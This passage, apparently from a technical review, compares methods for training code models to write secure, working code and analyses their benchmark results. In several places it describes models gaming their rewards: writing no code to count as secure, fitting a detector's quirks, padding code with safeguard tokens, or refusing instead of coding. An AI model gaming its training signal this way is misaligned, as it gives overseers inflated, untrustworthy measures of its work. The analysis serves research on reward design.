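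On APPS+, the smallest model passed more tests when trained with the combined reward (31 percent) than with the test reward alone (25 percent). A type checker catches some mistakes that also make a program fail, so the added reward may have helped the model pass tests.

### The baseline that beat REAL

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the reference solutions in the training data, without reinforcement learning. The joint rates compare as follows.

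| Model | SecCodePLT+: untrained | Fine-tuned | REAL | SafeSQL: untrained | Fine-tuned | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4% | 46% | 40% | 20% | 55% | 69% |
| 3B | 11% | 46% | 60% | 27% | 68% | 85% |
| 7B | 11% | 46% | 62% | 59% | 73% | 86% |

Fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on SecCodePLT+ at 0.5 billion parameters, by 75 tasks to 65. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, since reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds by itself. Before training, the model wrote secure, working code for only 6 of the 164 tasks. The ten-task difference could also be due to chance, and they don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

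The pass rates behind these figures favour fine-tuning much more strongly. On SecCodePLT+, the fine-tuned models passed all the tests on 87 to 89 percent of the tasks, more than any model trained with rewards. The models rewarded only for passing tests reached 73 to 78 percent. A 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 13 to 87 percent after training on 655 examples, so its training data probably included tasks much like the test tasks.

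The methods from the audits, SafeCoder, SVEN, CodeGuard+ and PromSec, did far worse than either. Applied to the 7-billion-parameter model, they reached joint rates of 10 to 14 percent on SecCodePLT+, compared with 11 percent for the untrained model. On SafeSQL all four lowered the joint rate, and PromSec cut the pass rate from 65 to 9 percent.

### The detector that both rewards and grades

REAL's lead over fine-tuning on SecCodePLT+ depends entirely on the secure rate, which is measured by the same detector that supplied the security reward. A model can raise this rate by writing safer code, or by learning to use insecure patterns the detector misses and avoid harmless ones it flags. The published scores can't show how much each contributed.

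This problem affects some results more than others. The models that Yao and colleagues trained on tests alone got no reward from the detector, so they could not learn its quirks. The sharp drop in secure database code under the tests-only reward is therefore better supported than the rise from 39 to 83 percent under the combined reward. The problem doesn't affect pass rates, which don't depend on the detector.

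The fine-tuned models' results suggest that the choice of detector matters. These models learned from reference solutions that Yao and colleagues describe as safe, and they reproduced the required behaviour on nearly nine tasks in ten. Yet the detector flagged about half of their programs. It cleared 83 of 164 each for the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 84 for the model with 7 billion. Such close agreement across model sizes is unlikely to be chance. The detector may be too cautious and also flag many of the reference solutions, in which case part of REAL's advantage is that its models learned to avoid harmless code that triggers the detector. Alternatively, many reference solutions may really be vulnerable, and the fine-tuned models copied the flaws. Running the detector on the reference solutions would help test these explanations, but Yao and colleagues don't report that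 result.

The same difficulty affects their comparison of two kinds of security reward. Both task sets come with security tests, so they trained a second group of models with those tests in place of the detector. On SecCodePLT+ at 7 billion parameters:

| Security reward | Pass rate | Secure rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests | 63% | 47% | 32% |
| Detector | 76% | 83% | 62% |

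Yao and colleagues conclude that program analysis is the better training signal, and the detector-trained models scored higher at every size on both task sets. But the detector also determines the secure rate, which favors the models trained with it. A cautious detector could flag code that withstands real attacks. Grading both groups with the security tests as well would have been fairer.

The difference in pass rates is harder to dismiss, because the detector isn't used to measure them. The models trained with security tests solved fewer of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, by 9 to 13 percentage points. On SafeSQL, the gap was 31 points for the smallest model and one task for the largest. So the detector may well have been the more useful reward, for reasons Yao and colleagues don't explore, even if its lead in security is exaggerated. When Le and colleagues used REAL's analyzer as a reward and graded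 the models on held-out tests, the joint rate was 38.75 percent at 3 billion parameters and 57.13 percent at 7 billion.

### Security training without unit tests

SecCoderX avoids one version of this problem because the 8-billion-parameter model that scores security during training is not used in the final grading. It introduces another version because its reward includes no functional tests, only a comparison with the model's answer before training. Wu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, generating ten answers per prompt and excluding prompts whose original answer had fewer than five lines. They then measured safety (the secure rate), functionality and ESR. The figures below, from before and after training, are averages over CWEval and CyberSecEval.

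| Model | Safety | Functionality | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 43.99 → 48.97 | 39.39 → 41.76 | 19.96 → 21.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.58 → 55.36 | 52.36 → 50.99 | 28.44 → 31.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.57 → 54.03 | 57.25 → 56.31 | 32.45 → 35.82 |

Wu and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in ESR of about 10 percent, which is relative to the starting value. The absolute gains are 2.0 to 3.5 points. Functionality changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction, so the models became safer without a large loss of function on average.

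ESR rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points on CyberSecEval, where a language model grades functionality. On CWEval, which runs tests, it rose by 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 1.4 for the 7B model but fell from 18.96 to 18.07 for CodeLlama. CWEval has 119 tasks, so CodeLlama's loss amounts to about one program and the 7B model's gain to less than two.

The 7B result on CWEval also shows that security can rise without much gain in usable code. The model wrote 40 secure programs before training and 46 after it. Multiplying ESR by 119 gives the functional credit for those programs, which rose from 39.2 to 40.8, so the gain of six secure programs added only 1.6 programs' worth of working code. The average secure program passed 98 percent of its tests before training and 89 percent afterwards.

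Wu and colleagues also tested general programming on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more tests to the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose for all three models on both benchmarks, though the training included no general coding data. The chance of solving it within ten attempts fell in three of the six cases. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, it fell from 67.2 to 62.7 percent. This pattern would appear if the models' answers had become more alike, because extra attempts help less when they repeat one another.

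### What each part of SecCoderX's reward does

Wu and colleagues then retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one part of the reward removed at a time. Average functionality is the credit that secure programs earn (ESR) plus the credit that insecure programs earn. The last column, calculated from their scores, is functionality minus ESR, a measure of how much working but vulnerable code each version writes.

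| Version | Safety | Functionality | ESR | Credit from insecure programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 | 24.80 |
| Full reward | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 | 20.49 |
| No vulnerability reward | 48.08 | 59.69 | 33.21 | 26.48 |
| No length reward | 48.30 | 57.13 | 33.52 | 23.61 |
| No syntax-tree similarity | 56.00 | 50.76 | 36.36 | 14.40 |
| No format reward | 55.42 | 54.64 | 36.43 | 18.21 |

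Wu and colleagues say the format reward has little effect because these models already put their code in marked blocks. Removing it still moved safety by 1.39 points, functionality by 1.67 and ESR by 0.61, so other changes of that size should probably be treated as noise until someone repeats the runs.

Removing the vulnerability reward lowered safety by 5.95 points and raised functionality by 3.38. Safety fell almost to its level before training, so this term accounts for nearly all of the security gain. The extra functionality doesn't help anyone who wants secure code, because credit from insecure programs rose by 6.0 points while ESR fell by 2.6.

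Wu and colleagues attribute the rebound to functionality being the only thing left to optimise, but their reward formula makes that doubtful. The formula multiplies the similarity score by the vulnerability score, so setting the vulnerability score to zero removes similarity too. The remaining terms reward formatting and a similar number of lines, and neither measures whether the program works. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they changed this multiplication for the run.

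Removing the syntax-tree similarity term lowered functionality by 5.55 points, but safety rose slightly and ESR rose by 0.54. Wu and colleagues conclude that similarity is critical for keeping the original logic in place. That holds for average functionality. But functionality credit from insecure programs fell by 6.1 points, more than the total loss, so on average the term was preserving code that worked but was still vulnerable.

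Results on the two benchmarks differ here as well. On CWEval, removing the similarity term cut functionality from 56.09 to 47.04 but raised ESR from 34.31 to 37.03, or by about three programs. The part of the functionality score that came from insecure programs fell from 21.8 to 10.0. On CyberSecEval, functionality fell by 2.05 points and ESR by 1.64, so most of the loss was in secure, working code, as Wu and colleagues' explanation would predict.

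The reward counts similarity only when a program is safe, but the similarity term also preserves insecure programs because the model doesn't learn a separate habit for each kind. Rewarding the model for staying close to its old answers on safe programs keeps it closer to its old answers in general, and many of those were vulnerable. When the model fails to find a repair, the similarity term leads it to write working but insecure code, whereas without the term it more often writes code that doesn't work. A score such as ESR gives no points for either result.

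One stated purpose of the length reward was to discourage empty code. If it had been preventing a drift toward short, useless programs, removing it should have raised safety and lowered functionality. Instead, safety fell by 5.73 points and functionality rose by 0.82. The researchers suggest that the length limits narrow the model's search to small repairs near its original answer, but they report no test of this. Without the length reward, this model showed no sign of turning to empty code, although the similarity reward still favored fuller programs.

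### The missing curve

The natural way to measure the trade-off is to train at many values of *a*, the weight on security in REAL's reward, and plot the pass rate against the secure rate. Yao and colleagues don't report such an experiment, and there doesn't seem to be a published one for any security reward.

Yao and colleagues' ablation supplies three points on the curve, because tests only is *a* = 0, analyzer only is *a* = 1, and the combined reward is probably *a* = 0.5. On SecCodePLT+, the 7-billion-parameter model has pass and secure rates of 78 and 35 percent with tests only, 76 and 83 percent with the combined reward, and 34 and 84 percent with the analyzer only. These points form a sharp corner, so the combined-reward model has the highest weighted sum of the two rates for any *a* between about 0.05 and 0.98. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the range is narrower, from about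 0.18 to 0.80. This suggests that moderate changes in the weight matter little for the larger model and more for the smaller one, but it doesn't show what training at *a* = 0.1 would produce.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with REAL, comes closest to providing a trade-off curve. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on SafeSQL and plotted the Pareto front of accuracy and security, the set of model versions that no other version beats on one measure without losing on the other. They compared fixed weights with two methods that adjust the reward during training. One raises the reward when a new version of the model extends the front. The other shifts weight toward objectives whose training updates are large and also help the other objectives. Both produced better trade-offs than the fixed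 weights, and the second did best. Lu and colleagues show these results only as a plot, and they did not vary the security weight step by step.

Part of their case against fixed weights is geometric. Suppose three models have accuracy and security of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and 0.5 and 0.5. Neither lopsided model beats the balanced one on both measures, but a weighted sum would never select the balanced model, because its sum is always 0.5 and one of the others scores at least 0.55 at every weight. This objection has little force for REAL, whose combined model lies far above the line between the two extremes.

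Lu and colleagues varied fixed weights on mathematics problems, where the objectives were accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. With GRPO, halving the weight on accuracy made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 83.6 percent at a weight of 0.5, 83.0 percent at 0.33 and 83.5 percent at 0.25. *DeepGuard* reports a similar result from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to write secure code. Changing the weight on the security term in the training loss had comparatively little effect on pass and joint rates within a reasonable range. The weight on staying close to the original model mattered more, since too little lowered the pass rate and too much limited the security gains. Neither experiment varied the weight on security in a reward.

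When a model learns each objective may matter more than how heavily that objective is weighted. Yao and colleagues saw the security reward level off before the functional one, and Lu and colleagues found that objectives generally stop improving at different points in training. In their mathematics runs, the adaptive method cut the weight on short answers from a third to about a fifth and moved most of the difference to accuracy, which was slower to improve.

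*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes the same pattern when training adds easy rewards, such as those for correct formatting and syntax, to unit tests. The easy rewards raised the total and the format score came close to its maximum, while the reward from tests stayed low and noisy. The study recommends easy rewards for keeping training stable early on, but warns that without careful weighting they can overwhelm the tests and inflate the total while correctness hardly improves. Total reward in a security run could also rise with little gain in correctness, since the model can collect most of the security reward long before it learns to solve the task.

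## Training in stages, on selected tokens or on filtered examples

A weighted sum of security and function rewards gives each program a single score, which applies to every token in it. Several research groups have tried to avoid choosing a weight by training in stages, applying the security signal only to the few tokens that make code safe, mixing security examples with ordinary coding ones, or training only on programs that passed both security and functional tests. These methods still trade security against function, but the balance depends on the choice of data, tokens or stages.

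### Learning the rules before earning rewards

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, larger than those in most experiments of this kind. The first stage teaches the model to reason about security rules:

1. The researchers give the model a request, general safety guidelines and the specific rules that an answer is likely to break. For a request to load a YAML settings file, the rules would recommend `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`.
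2. The model writes eight answers, each with a security analysis followed by code or a refusal.
3. Automatic checks grade the answers. Amazon's static analyzer CodeGuru checks security, unit tests check ordinary coding tasks, and a language model judges whether an answer helps an attacker.
4. The researchers keep one answer that passed, replace the detailed rules with a short reminder, and fine-tune the model on the result, so it has to recall the rules itself.

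The second stage uses GRPO on about 143,000 prompts, of which 78,000 concern code security and 46,000 are ordinary coding tasks. Each prompt comes with its own checks, and an answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. CodeGuru grades the code on security prompts, and unit tests grade it on ordinary ones. The mix of prompts therefore sets the balance between security and working code, with no need for a formula that weighs the two within one program.

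The model soon exploited this reward by writing no code, which always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues then gave the full reward on security prompts only if the answer contained code and the code was secure. A refusal without code received 0.8, because some prompts are requests for deliberately vulnerable programs.

Under this rule, writing code has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the code has more than an 80 percent chance of passing CodeGuru. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote secure code 40 to 65 percent of the time on two benchmarks, so refusing would often have had the higher expected reward at first. Yet the model didn't shift toward refusing. The share of harmless but security-sounding requests it answered with secure code rose from 83.9 to 97.3 percent. It probably helped that some training prompts were basic security questions, where refusing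 earned no reward.

Under this rule, a function whose body is only `pass` could still earn 1 on a security prompt, because it contains code and has no vulnerability. Only the ordinary coding prompts, which have tests, discourage such answers.

These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Measure | Untrained | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
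| Secure rate, CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Secure rate, CyberSecEval | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Joint rate, CWEval (Python) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Pass rate, HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Pass rate, MBPP+ | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Liu and colleagues report a 3 percent improvement on HumanEval+ and a 3 percent loss on MBPP+, two tests of general coding. These are relative changes, equal to 2.5 and 2.1 percentage points. The MBPP+ loss came from rule learning, and reinforcement learning recovered about half of it.

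Changes of this size may mean little. Another experiment changed only how GRPO picks its prompts. To offset groups with uniform scores, the new method adjusts the number of prompts in each batch according to how many groups were useful in the last one. It scored 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ than an existing method that discards surplus prompts, a larger gain than the whole training recipe produced.

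The joint rate also improved much less than the secure rates did. CWEval's Python scores are all multiples of 4 percent, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so the model went from 12 secure, working programs to 13. CodeLMSec checks security with CodeQL and doesn't test whether the code works, so the rise in its secure rate from 39.6 to 98.4 percent doesn't show whether the model wrote more usable programs.

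### From spotting flaws to writing safe code

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a curriculum of increasingly difficult security tasks. Its data pipeline, Vul2Safe, starts with 3,289 samples of real vulnerable code. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, repairs each sample and writes requests that might lead a programmer to introduce the original flaw. CodeQL and human spot checks verify the repairs. In the resulting 2,500 tasks, the model must spot a vulnerability, repair one, or write secure code from a request.

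Their training method, SRCode, fine-tunes the model on spotting and repairing, then uses PPO on writing. During PPO, a much larger teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a safeguard. Each token then receives its own reward:

```
token reward = score from a reward model
             + 0.2, if the token is part of a safeguard
             − penalty / program length, if the program is vulnerable
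```

In the secure version of the price function, the teacher might mark the question-mark placeholders and the separate list of values. An empty function gets no bonus because it has no safeguards to mark, whereas an analyzer's reward would still credit it.

The formula adds 0.2 to the reward for every additional safeguard token, so a model could gain by adding unnecessary checks. The penalty for a vulnerable program is capped at 0.2, and if that cap applies to the program as a whole, a single safeguard token cancels it. Computing the reward also doesn't involve running the code, so only the reward model's score can discourage a program that doesn't work.

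Quan and colleagues measured general coding ability with HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, in which the model has to solve a problem and then reuse its solution to solve a harder one. The results before and after training are in percent.

| Model | Joint rate, CWEval (C/C++) | Secure rate, CodeLMSec | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 21.2 → 23.1 | 73.4 → 79.0 | 59.1 → 60.4 | 55.0 → 55.6 |
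| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9 → 38.5 | 75.9 → 88.7 | 65.9 → 69.5 | 64.8 → 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.0 → 32.7 | 57.4 → 86.7 | 55.6 → 55.6 | 57.1 → 57.9 |

General coding performance didn't drop, and the joint rate rose for all three models. The CWEval scores are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the gains would be one task for the smallest model, five for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for DeepSeek-Coder.

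An ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model helps to explain where the gain comes from. The counts below are calculated from the published joint rates.

| Training | Secure, working programs out of 52 |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| PPO without token rewards | 14 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 16 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17 |
| PPO with token rewards | 18 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 20 |

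Token rewards added four programs both with and without the fine-tuning stage, while PPO without them did not help. The differences are small but consistent.

One example suggests how token rewards might preserve functionality. A task asks for C code that reads an array element and returns −1 if the index is invalid. After PPO without token rewards, the model checked the index but shut down the program when the check failed. The SRCode model also prevented the illegal read, but it returned −1 as the task specified.

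### Training only where the two versions differ

Ordinary preference optimization compares a secure program with an insecure one as a whole, even when they differ in only a few tokens. Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), a method that Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, applies the preference only to the tokens that differ. The procedure is as follows:

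1. GPT-4o writes a task, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the flaw and its fix. Two analyzers check the secure program, and GPT-4o revises it once. This produced 9,987 examples covering 431 kinds of weakness.
2. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model to write the explanation and then the secure program.
3. A standard text-comparison tool marks the tokens that differ between the two programs.
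4. The model trains on this loss:

```
loss = − log σ(Δ − γ) − α × (log-probability of the unmarked tokens in the secure answer)

Δ = β × [ (log-probability of marked secure tokens) / (length of secure program)
        − (log-probability of marked insecure tokens) / (length of insecure program) ]
```

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks as the model's preference for the secure tokens, Δ, rises above the margin γ. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the rest of the secure answer. For all models, the researchers set β to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05.

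For the price function, the marked tokens would be the placeholders and the list of values in the secure version, and the pasted-in variables in the insecure one. The function's name, the column names and the call to `fetchall` are the same in both versions, so they don't enter Δ. In principle this should preserve functionality, because the preference doesn't act directly on the tokens responsible for the function's ordinary behavior.

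The ablation on StarCoder2-7B only partly supports that reasoning. The middle column gives the share of valid programs with at least one security issue, and the last column gives the pass rate on HumanEvalX, a set of general programming problems.

| Version | Insecure programs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
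| Preference over whole programs | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| No term for unmarked tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| No explanation before the code | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| No fine-tuning stage | 12.1% | 35.5% |

Restricting the preference to the marked tokens greatly improved security but barely changed the pass rate. The fine-tuning term and the explanations protected functionality. Without the fine-tuning term, the model learned to write code that was incoherent or didn't parse. An analyzer may accept such code as secure.

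The loss helps to explain this because Δ measures only a difference, so the model can raise it while making both versions less likely. Suppose the model gives a secure token and an insecure one a probability of 20 percent each. If training lowers these to 10 and 0.1 percent, the preference for the secure token becomes much stronger, but the model writes it half as often. The lost probability goes to other tokens, which may be nonsense. The fine-tuning term counters this by keeping the rest of the secure answer likely.

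LPO improved general coding over the untrained model for all four models that Hasan and colleagues tested. But LPO starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so the fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned model. On the general benchmark MBXP, every model's pass rate was 0.3 to 3.5 points lower after LPO than after fine-tuning alone. Mistral-7B's pass rate on HumanEvalX also fell, from 37.1 to 28.7 percent, while its share of insecure programs on the security benchmark SecurityEval fell from 27.4 to 14.7 percent.

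The researchers read the failures and found that some models had added complexity for security, such as extra error handling or wrappers around simple library calls. The models' training data had the same problem. Having GPT-4o revise its secure programs three times instead of once reduced the share with security issues from 12.7 to 9.4 percent, but training on the further-revised programs lowered StarCoder2's pass rate to 36.5 percent.

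### Mixing in ordinary code

SafeCoder also trains on marked tokens, which make up about 9 percent of a program on average. To preserve general ability, He and colleagues mixed the security pairs with an ordinary instruction dataset 5 or 12 times larger. Each training step uses a random example from this mix, with the usual fine-tuning loss for ordinary examples and SafeCoder's security loss for security pairs.

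The relative size of the two datasets therefore serves as the weight. He and colleagues did not adjust that ratio because the models were already learning to write secure code. They did rebalance the security data by duplicating examples of rare combinations of weakness and programming language until each combination had at least 20 or 40. The pooled data was not chosen according to which ordinary skills the security training might damage, and later audits found that SafeCoder broke many programs that had worked.

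ProSec chooses its ordinary examples to counter specific side effects. Xu and colleagues begin with an ordinary task, such as printing the first character that appears only once in a string. Another model turns it into a task that could easily lead to vulnerable code, in this case building a web page that repeats the visitor's input. If the page doesn't clean that input, an attacker can insert a script that runs in other people's browsers.

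The model in training answers the web task several times, a static analyzer picks out the vulnerable answers, and the same model repairs them. Each repair gives a security pair, in which the repaired program is preferred to the vulnerable one.

Training on security pairs alone could teach the model to clean input in all the code it writes, including command-line programs where this would change the output. Xu and colleagues therefore add a utility pair for the original task, in which the ordinary answer is preferred to the repaired web code.

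To select the utility pairs, they first train a copy of the model on security pairs alone for 1,000 steps, saving it every 100 steps. At each saved point, they measure how likely the model is to write each repaired program and each ordinary answer. They favour ordinary answers that become less likely as the repairs become more likely, keep the top two for each security pair, and then drop the weakest fifth of the whole selection.

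The amount of ordinary data has a large effect. In this ablation, the ratio is the share of candidate utility pairs that Xu and colleagues sampled, and the last column is the pass rate on general coding tasks.

| Ratio | Selection | Vulnerable programs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Random | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | ProSec | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 0.3 | Random | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| 0.3 | ProSec | 27.5% | 42.1% |
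| 0.7 | Random | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| 0.7 | ProSec | 25.6% | 45.1% |

A model trained on too little ordinary data looks almost perfectly secure but can hardly write a working program. Raising the ratio of ordinary data from 0.3 to 0.7 slightly improved both security and pass rate. ProSec's selection produced safer models than random sampling at both ratios, though at 0.7 their pass rate was about two points lower.

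With the final recipe, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 50.6 to 33.5 percent for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0 to 26.0 percent for CodeLlama-7B. Average pass rates on two multilingual coding benchmarks rose by 1.8 and 3.5 points for Phi-3-mini, and by 4.1 and 5.4 points for CodeLlama. Xu and colleagues suggest that the security tasks are harder than typical training tasks, which may have helped. As with LPO, the security and coding scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to work out how often a program is both secure and correct. Later evaluations of ProSec have produced conflicting results about how well it works.

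### Learning only from runs that pass both tests

Fine-tuning can also enforce both requirements through the choice of examples, without any preference pairs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *AuraForge* for coding agents, which work inside a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands:

1. The researchers collect past security fixes from public projects, remove the affected feature, and write a request to rebuild it that doesn't mention security. This gives 679 tasks from 344 projects.
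2. An AI agent studies the public record of the vulnerability and lists ways to attack the feature. Another agent turns the list into security tests, which must fail on the old vulnerable code and pass on the fixed version.
3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, attempts the tasks, sometimes with security hints.
4. The researchers keep the 594 attempts that pass both the functional and the security tests, out of 2,218 valid ones. They remove the hints from the requests and fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B on these attempts.

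The tests matter because they determine what the small model is trained on. Developers' security tests often check for the specific fix that the project adopted. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues graded 2,450 working solutions, the developers' tests rejected 16.7 percent of the secure ones, while the generated tests rejected 2.8 percent. Both caught about 98 percent of the vulnerable ones. The two sets of tests agreed on 93 percent of the solutions, and the researchers treated those shared results as correct, so these rates leave out any mistakes that both sets made.

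The fine-tuned model faced two benchmarks of the same type, one with 186 Python tasks (SusVibes) and another with 82 in JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Training examples selected with | Python: pass rate | Python: joint rate | JS/TS: pass rate | JS/TS: joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Developers' security tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Generated security tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

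Fine-tuning more than doubled the number of working solutions and also raised the rate of solutions that were both secure and working. On the Python tasks, the number of secure and working solutions rose from 4 to 11. Most of that gain came from the increase in working code. Before training, 4 of the 24 working solutions were secure, and at that proportion the 52 working solutions after training would include about 9 secure ones.

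Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that generated tests give better training data than developers' tests. The difference was two secure, working solutions on each benchmark. The generated tests also covered more tasks (679 against 431), so the advantage may come from the quantity of data rather than its quality. The study didn't train a model on runs that passed only the functional tests, so it can't show how much the security filter contributed.

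### Practising security planning and testing

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, wanted to find out what insecure agents fail to do. They compared GPT 5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks that both solved, and found that the less secure Qwen model planned for the relevant risk and tested for it much less often. Their training recipe therefore begins by fine-tuning Qwen on 1,648 successful examples of four kinds:

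- 505 examples of ordinary feature requests
- 938 feature requests that name the weakness to avoid
- 95 examples of identifying the likely weaknesses before writing any code
- 110 examples of writing a test that fails on vulnerable code and passes on secure code

After that, the model follows one of two routes. One is GRPO, with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
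| The change can't be applied | −0.75 |
| Fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| Passes the functional tests only | 0.5 |
| Passes both | 1 |

This is a gated reward that puts function strictly before security. A program that doesn't work gets −0.5 whether or not it is secure, so deleting a feature to remove its vulnerability can never increase the reward.

The other method adds hints to that reward. A copy of the model gets detailed security hints, including specific attacks. The model in training doesn't get the hints but learns to match the copy's token probabilities. This guides training on every token, even when all attempts at a task fail.

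These results are percentages, averaged over three runs on two sets of tasks. The PatchEval-Gen tasks involve adding features to existing projects, and the AutoBaxBench tasks involve building web servers from scratch.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: pass rate | PatchEval-Gen: joint rate | AutoBaxBench: pass rate | AutoBaxBench: joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.33 | 13.33 | 33.73 | 18.49 |
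| Only the two kinds of coding example | 54.67 | 10.00 | 43.41 | 24.05 |
| All four kinds | 62.00 | 12.67 | 47.70 | 32.22 |
| All four, then GRPO | 60.67 | 14.00 | 50.95 | 33.89 |
| All four, then GRPO with hints | 60.00 | 15.33 | 46.82 | 32.94 |

The planning and testing examples seem valuable, since the model trained with them did better on every measure than one trained on a similar number of coding examples. On AutoBaxBench, fine-tuning on all four kinds of example raised the share of working solutions that were also secure from 55 to 68 percent. On PatchEval-Gen, however, no version of the full recipe changed the joint rate by more than two points.

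The last two rows need caution because both models appear to have been trained on the tasks used to evaluate them. Wang, Peng and colleagues describe the evaluation tasks as held out, but the evaluation sets contain 100 and 420 tasks, the same numbers they set aside for the second training stage.

Results on other benchmarks don't have this problem. On BaxBench, another set of web-server tasks, the best version raised the joint rate by 6.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests general software repair, the score rose from 60.9 to between 63.4 and 65.0 percent, depending on the version.

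The researchers also looked separately at tasks involving types of weakness that were absent from the training data:

| Tasks with unfamiliar weaknesses | Untrained | Fine-tuned | With GRPO | With GRPO and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (78 tasks), pass rate | 20.5% | 30.8% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| SusVibes, joint rate | 7.7% | 12.8% | 15.4% | 19.2% |
| BaxBench (140 tasks), pass rate | 31.4% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 40.0% |
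| BaxBench, joint rate | 10.7% | 13.6% | 17.9% | 13.6% |

Hints helped most on SusVibes, while GRPO without hints did better on BaxBench. Wang, Peng and colleagues link this to how often the model succeeds during training. About 30 percent of its attempts on AutoBaxBench earned the full reward, compared with 15 percent on PatchEval-Gen, which resembles SusVibes. When few attempts succeed, the model learns little from the reward, and hints can make up for that.

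### Does the order of training matter?

None of these seven studies isolates the effect of order. A direct test would train two copies of the same model with the same data and compute, one on functionality first and the other on security first, and compare their joint rates. A third copy, trained on a mix of both throughout, would show whether training in stages helps.

The closest experiment is an ablation of SRCode's curriculum, but it changes only the order of the security tasks:

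| Order of tasks | Secure rate, CodeLMSec | Pass rate, HumanEval Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 88.7% | 69.5% |
| Difficulty order broken | 85.5% | 66.6% |
| Random mixture | 86.2% | 69.1% |
| Repair tasks removed | 83.2% | 68.1% |

The easy-to-hard order did best, though it beat the random mixture by only 0.4 points on general coding. Quan and colleagues don't report joint rates for these versions.

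Xu and colleagues provide indirect evidence on when to train on security data. They compared two CodeLlama-7B models, one with SafeCoder's security data mixed into its instruction training and one that received the same data afterwards. The second model produced slightly fewer vulnerable programs (40.3 against 42.9 percent) and had a higher average pass rate on the multilingual version of HumanEval (27.8 against 19.8 percent). But the models also differed in their ordinary instruction training and in the loss used for the security data, so timing may not explain these results.

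Other ablations remove a stage instead of moving it, which also removes that stage's data and computation. Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without rule learning only in a preliminary experiment. They describe this approach as ineffective and don't include the experiment in their results. Both of PurpCode's stages also mix security with ordinary coding, so even a full comparison of the stages would not have tested security training against ordinary coding training.

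Either order could cause problems. Training for functionality first would produce more working programs for a later security reward to compare, and would make the model less likely to write empty code to earn that reward. But in Yao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding only passed tests nearly eliminated secure database code, so a later security stage might have to start from a very low rate of secure code. If security came first, a later stage that rewarded only passed tests could undo the security gains in the same way. PurpCode and SecureVibe reduce this risk by rewarding both properties in their final stage.

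## Training runs graded by tests the reward never used

REAL trained its models with the same detector that later graded their security, so part of their gain may come from learning to satisfy that detector. Le and colleagues kept REAL's code, its 655 training tasks, its functional reward and its equal weighting of function and security, and changed only the check used for the security half of the reward. They then graded each model on 164 other tasks with the task set's own unit tests and security tests, which the reward had never used.

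Le and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with eight answers per prompt and 50 passes through the training tasks. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

### Attacking a program and reading the result

One of the security rewards is FALCON, Le and colleagues' own method, which attacks a program instead of analysing its source code:

1. A language model, the attacker, reads the task and a program and writes short scripts that call the program with hostile input. The scripts don't state what the right output would be or whether the program is secure.
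2. Automatic checks throw out misleading scripts. A script might replace the function it is supposed to attack, or open a secret file itself and then report a leak.
3. The remaining scripts run in a sealed environment, and FALCON records the inputs, outputs, errors and side effects.
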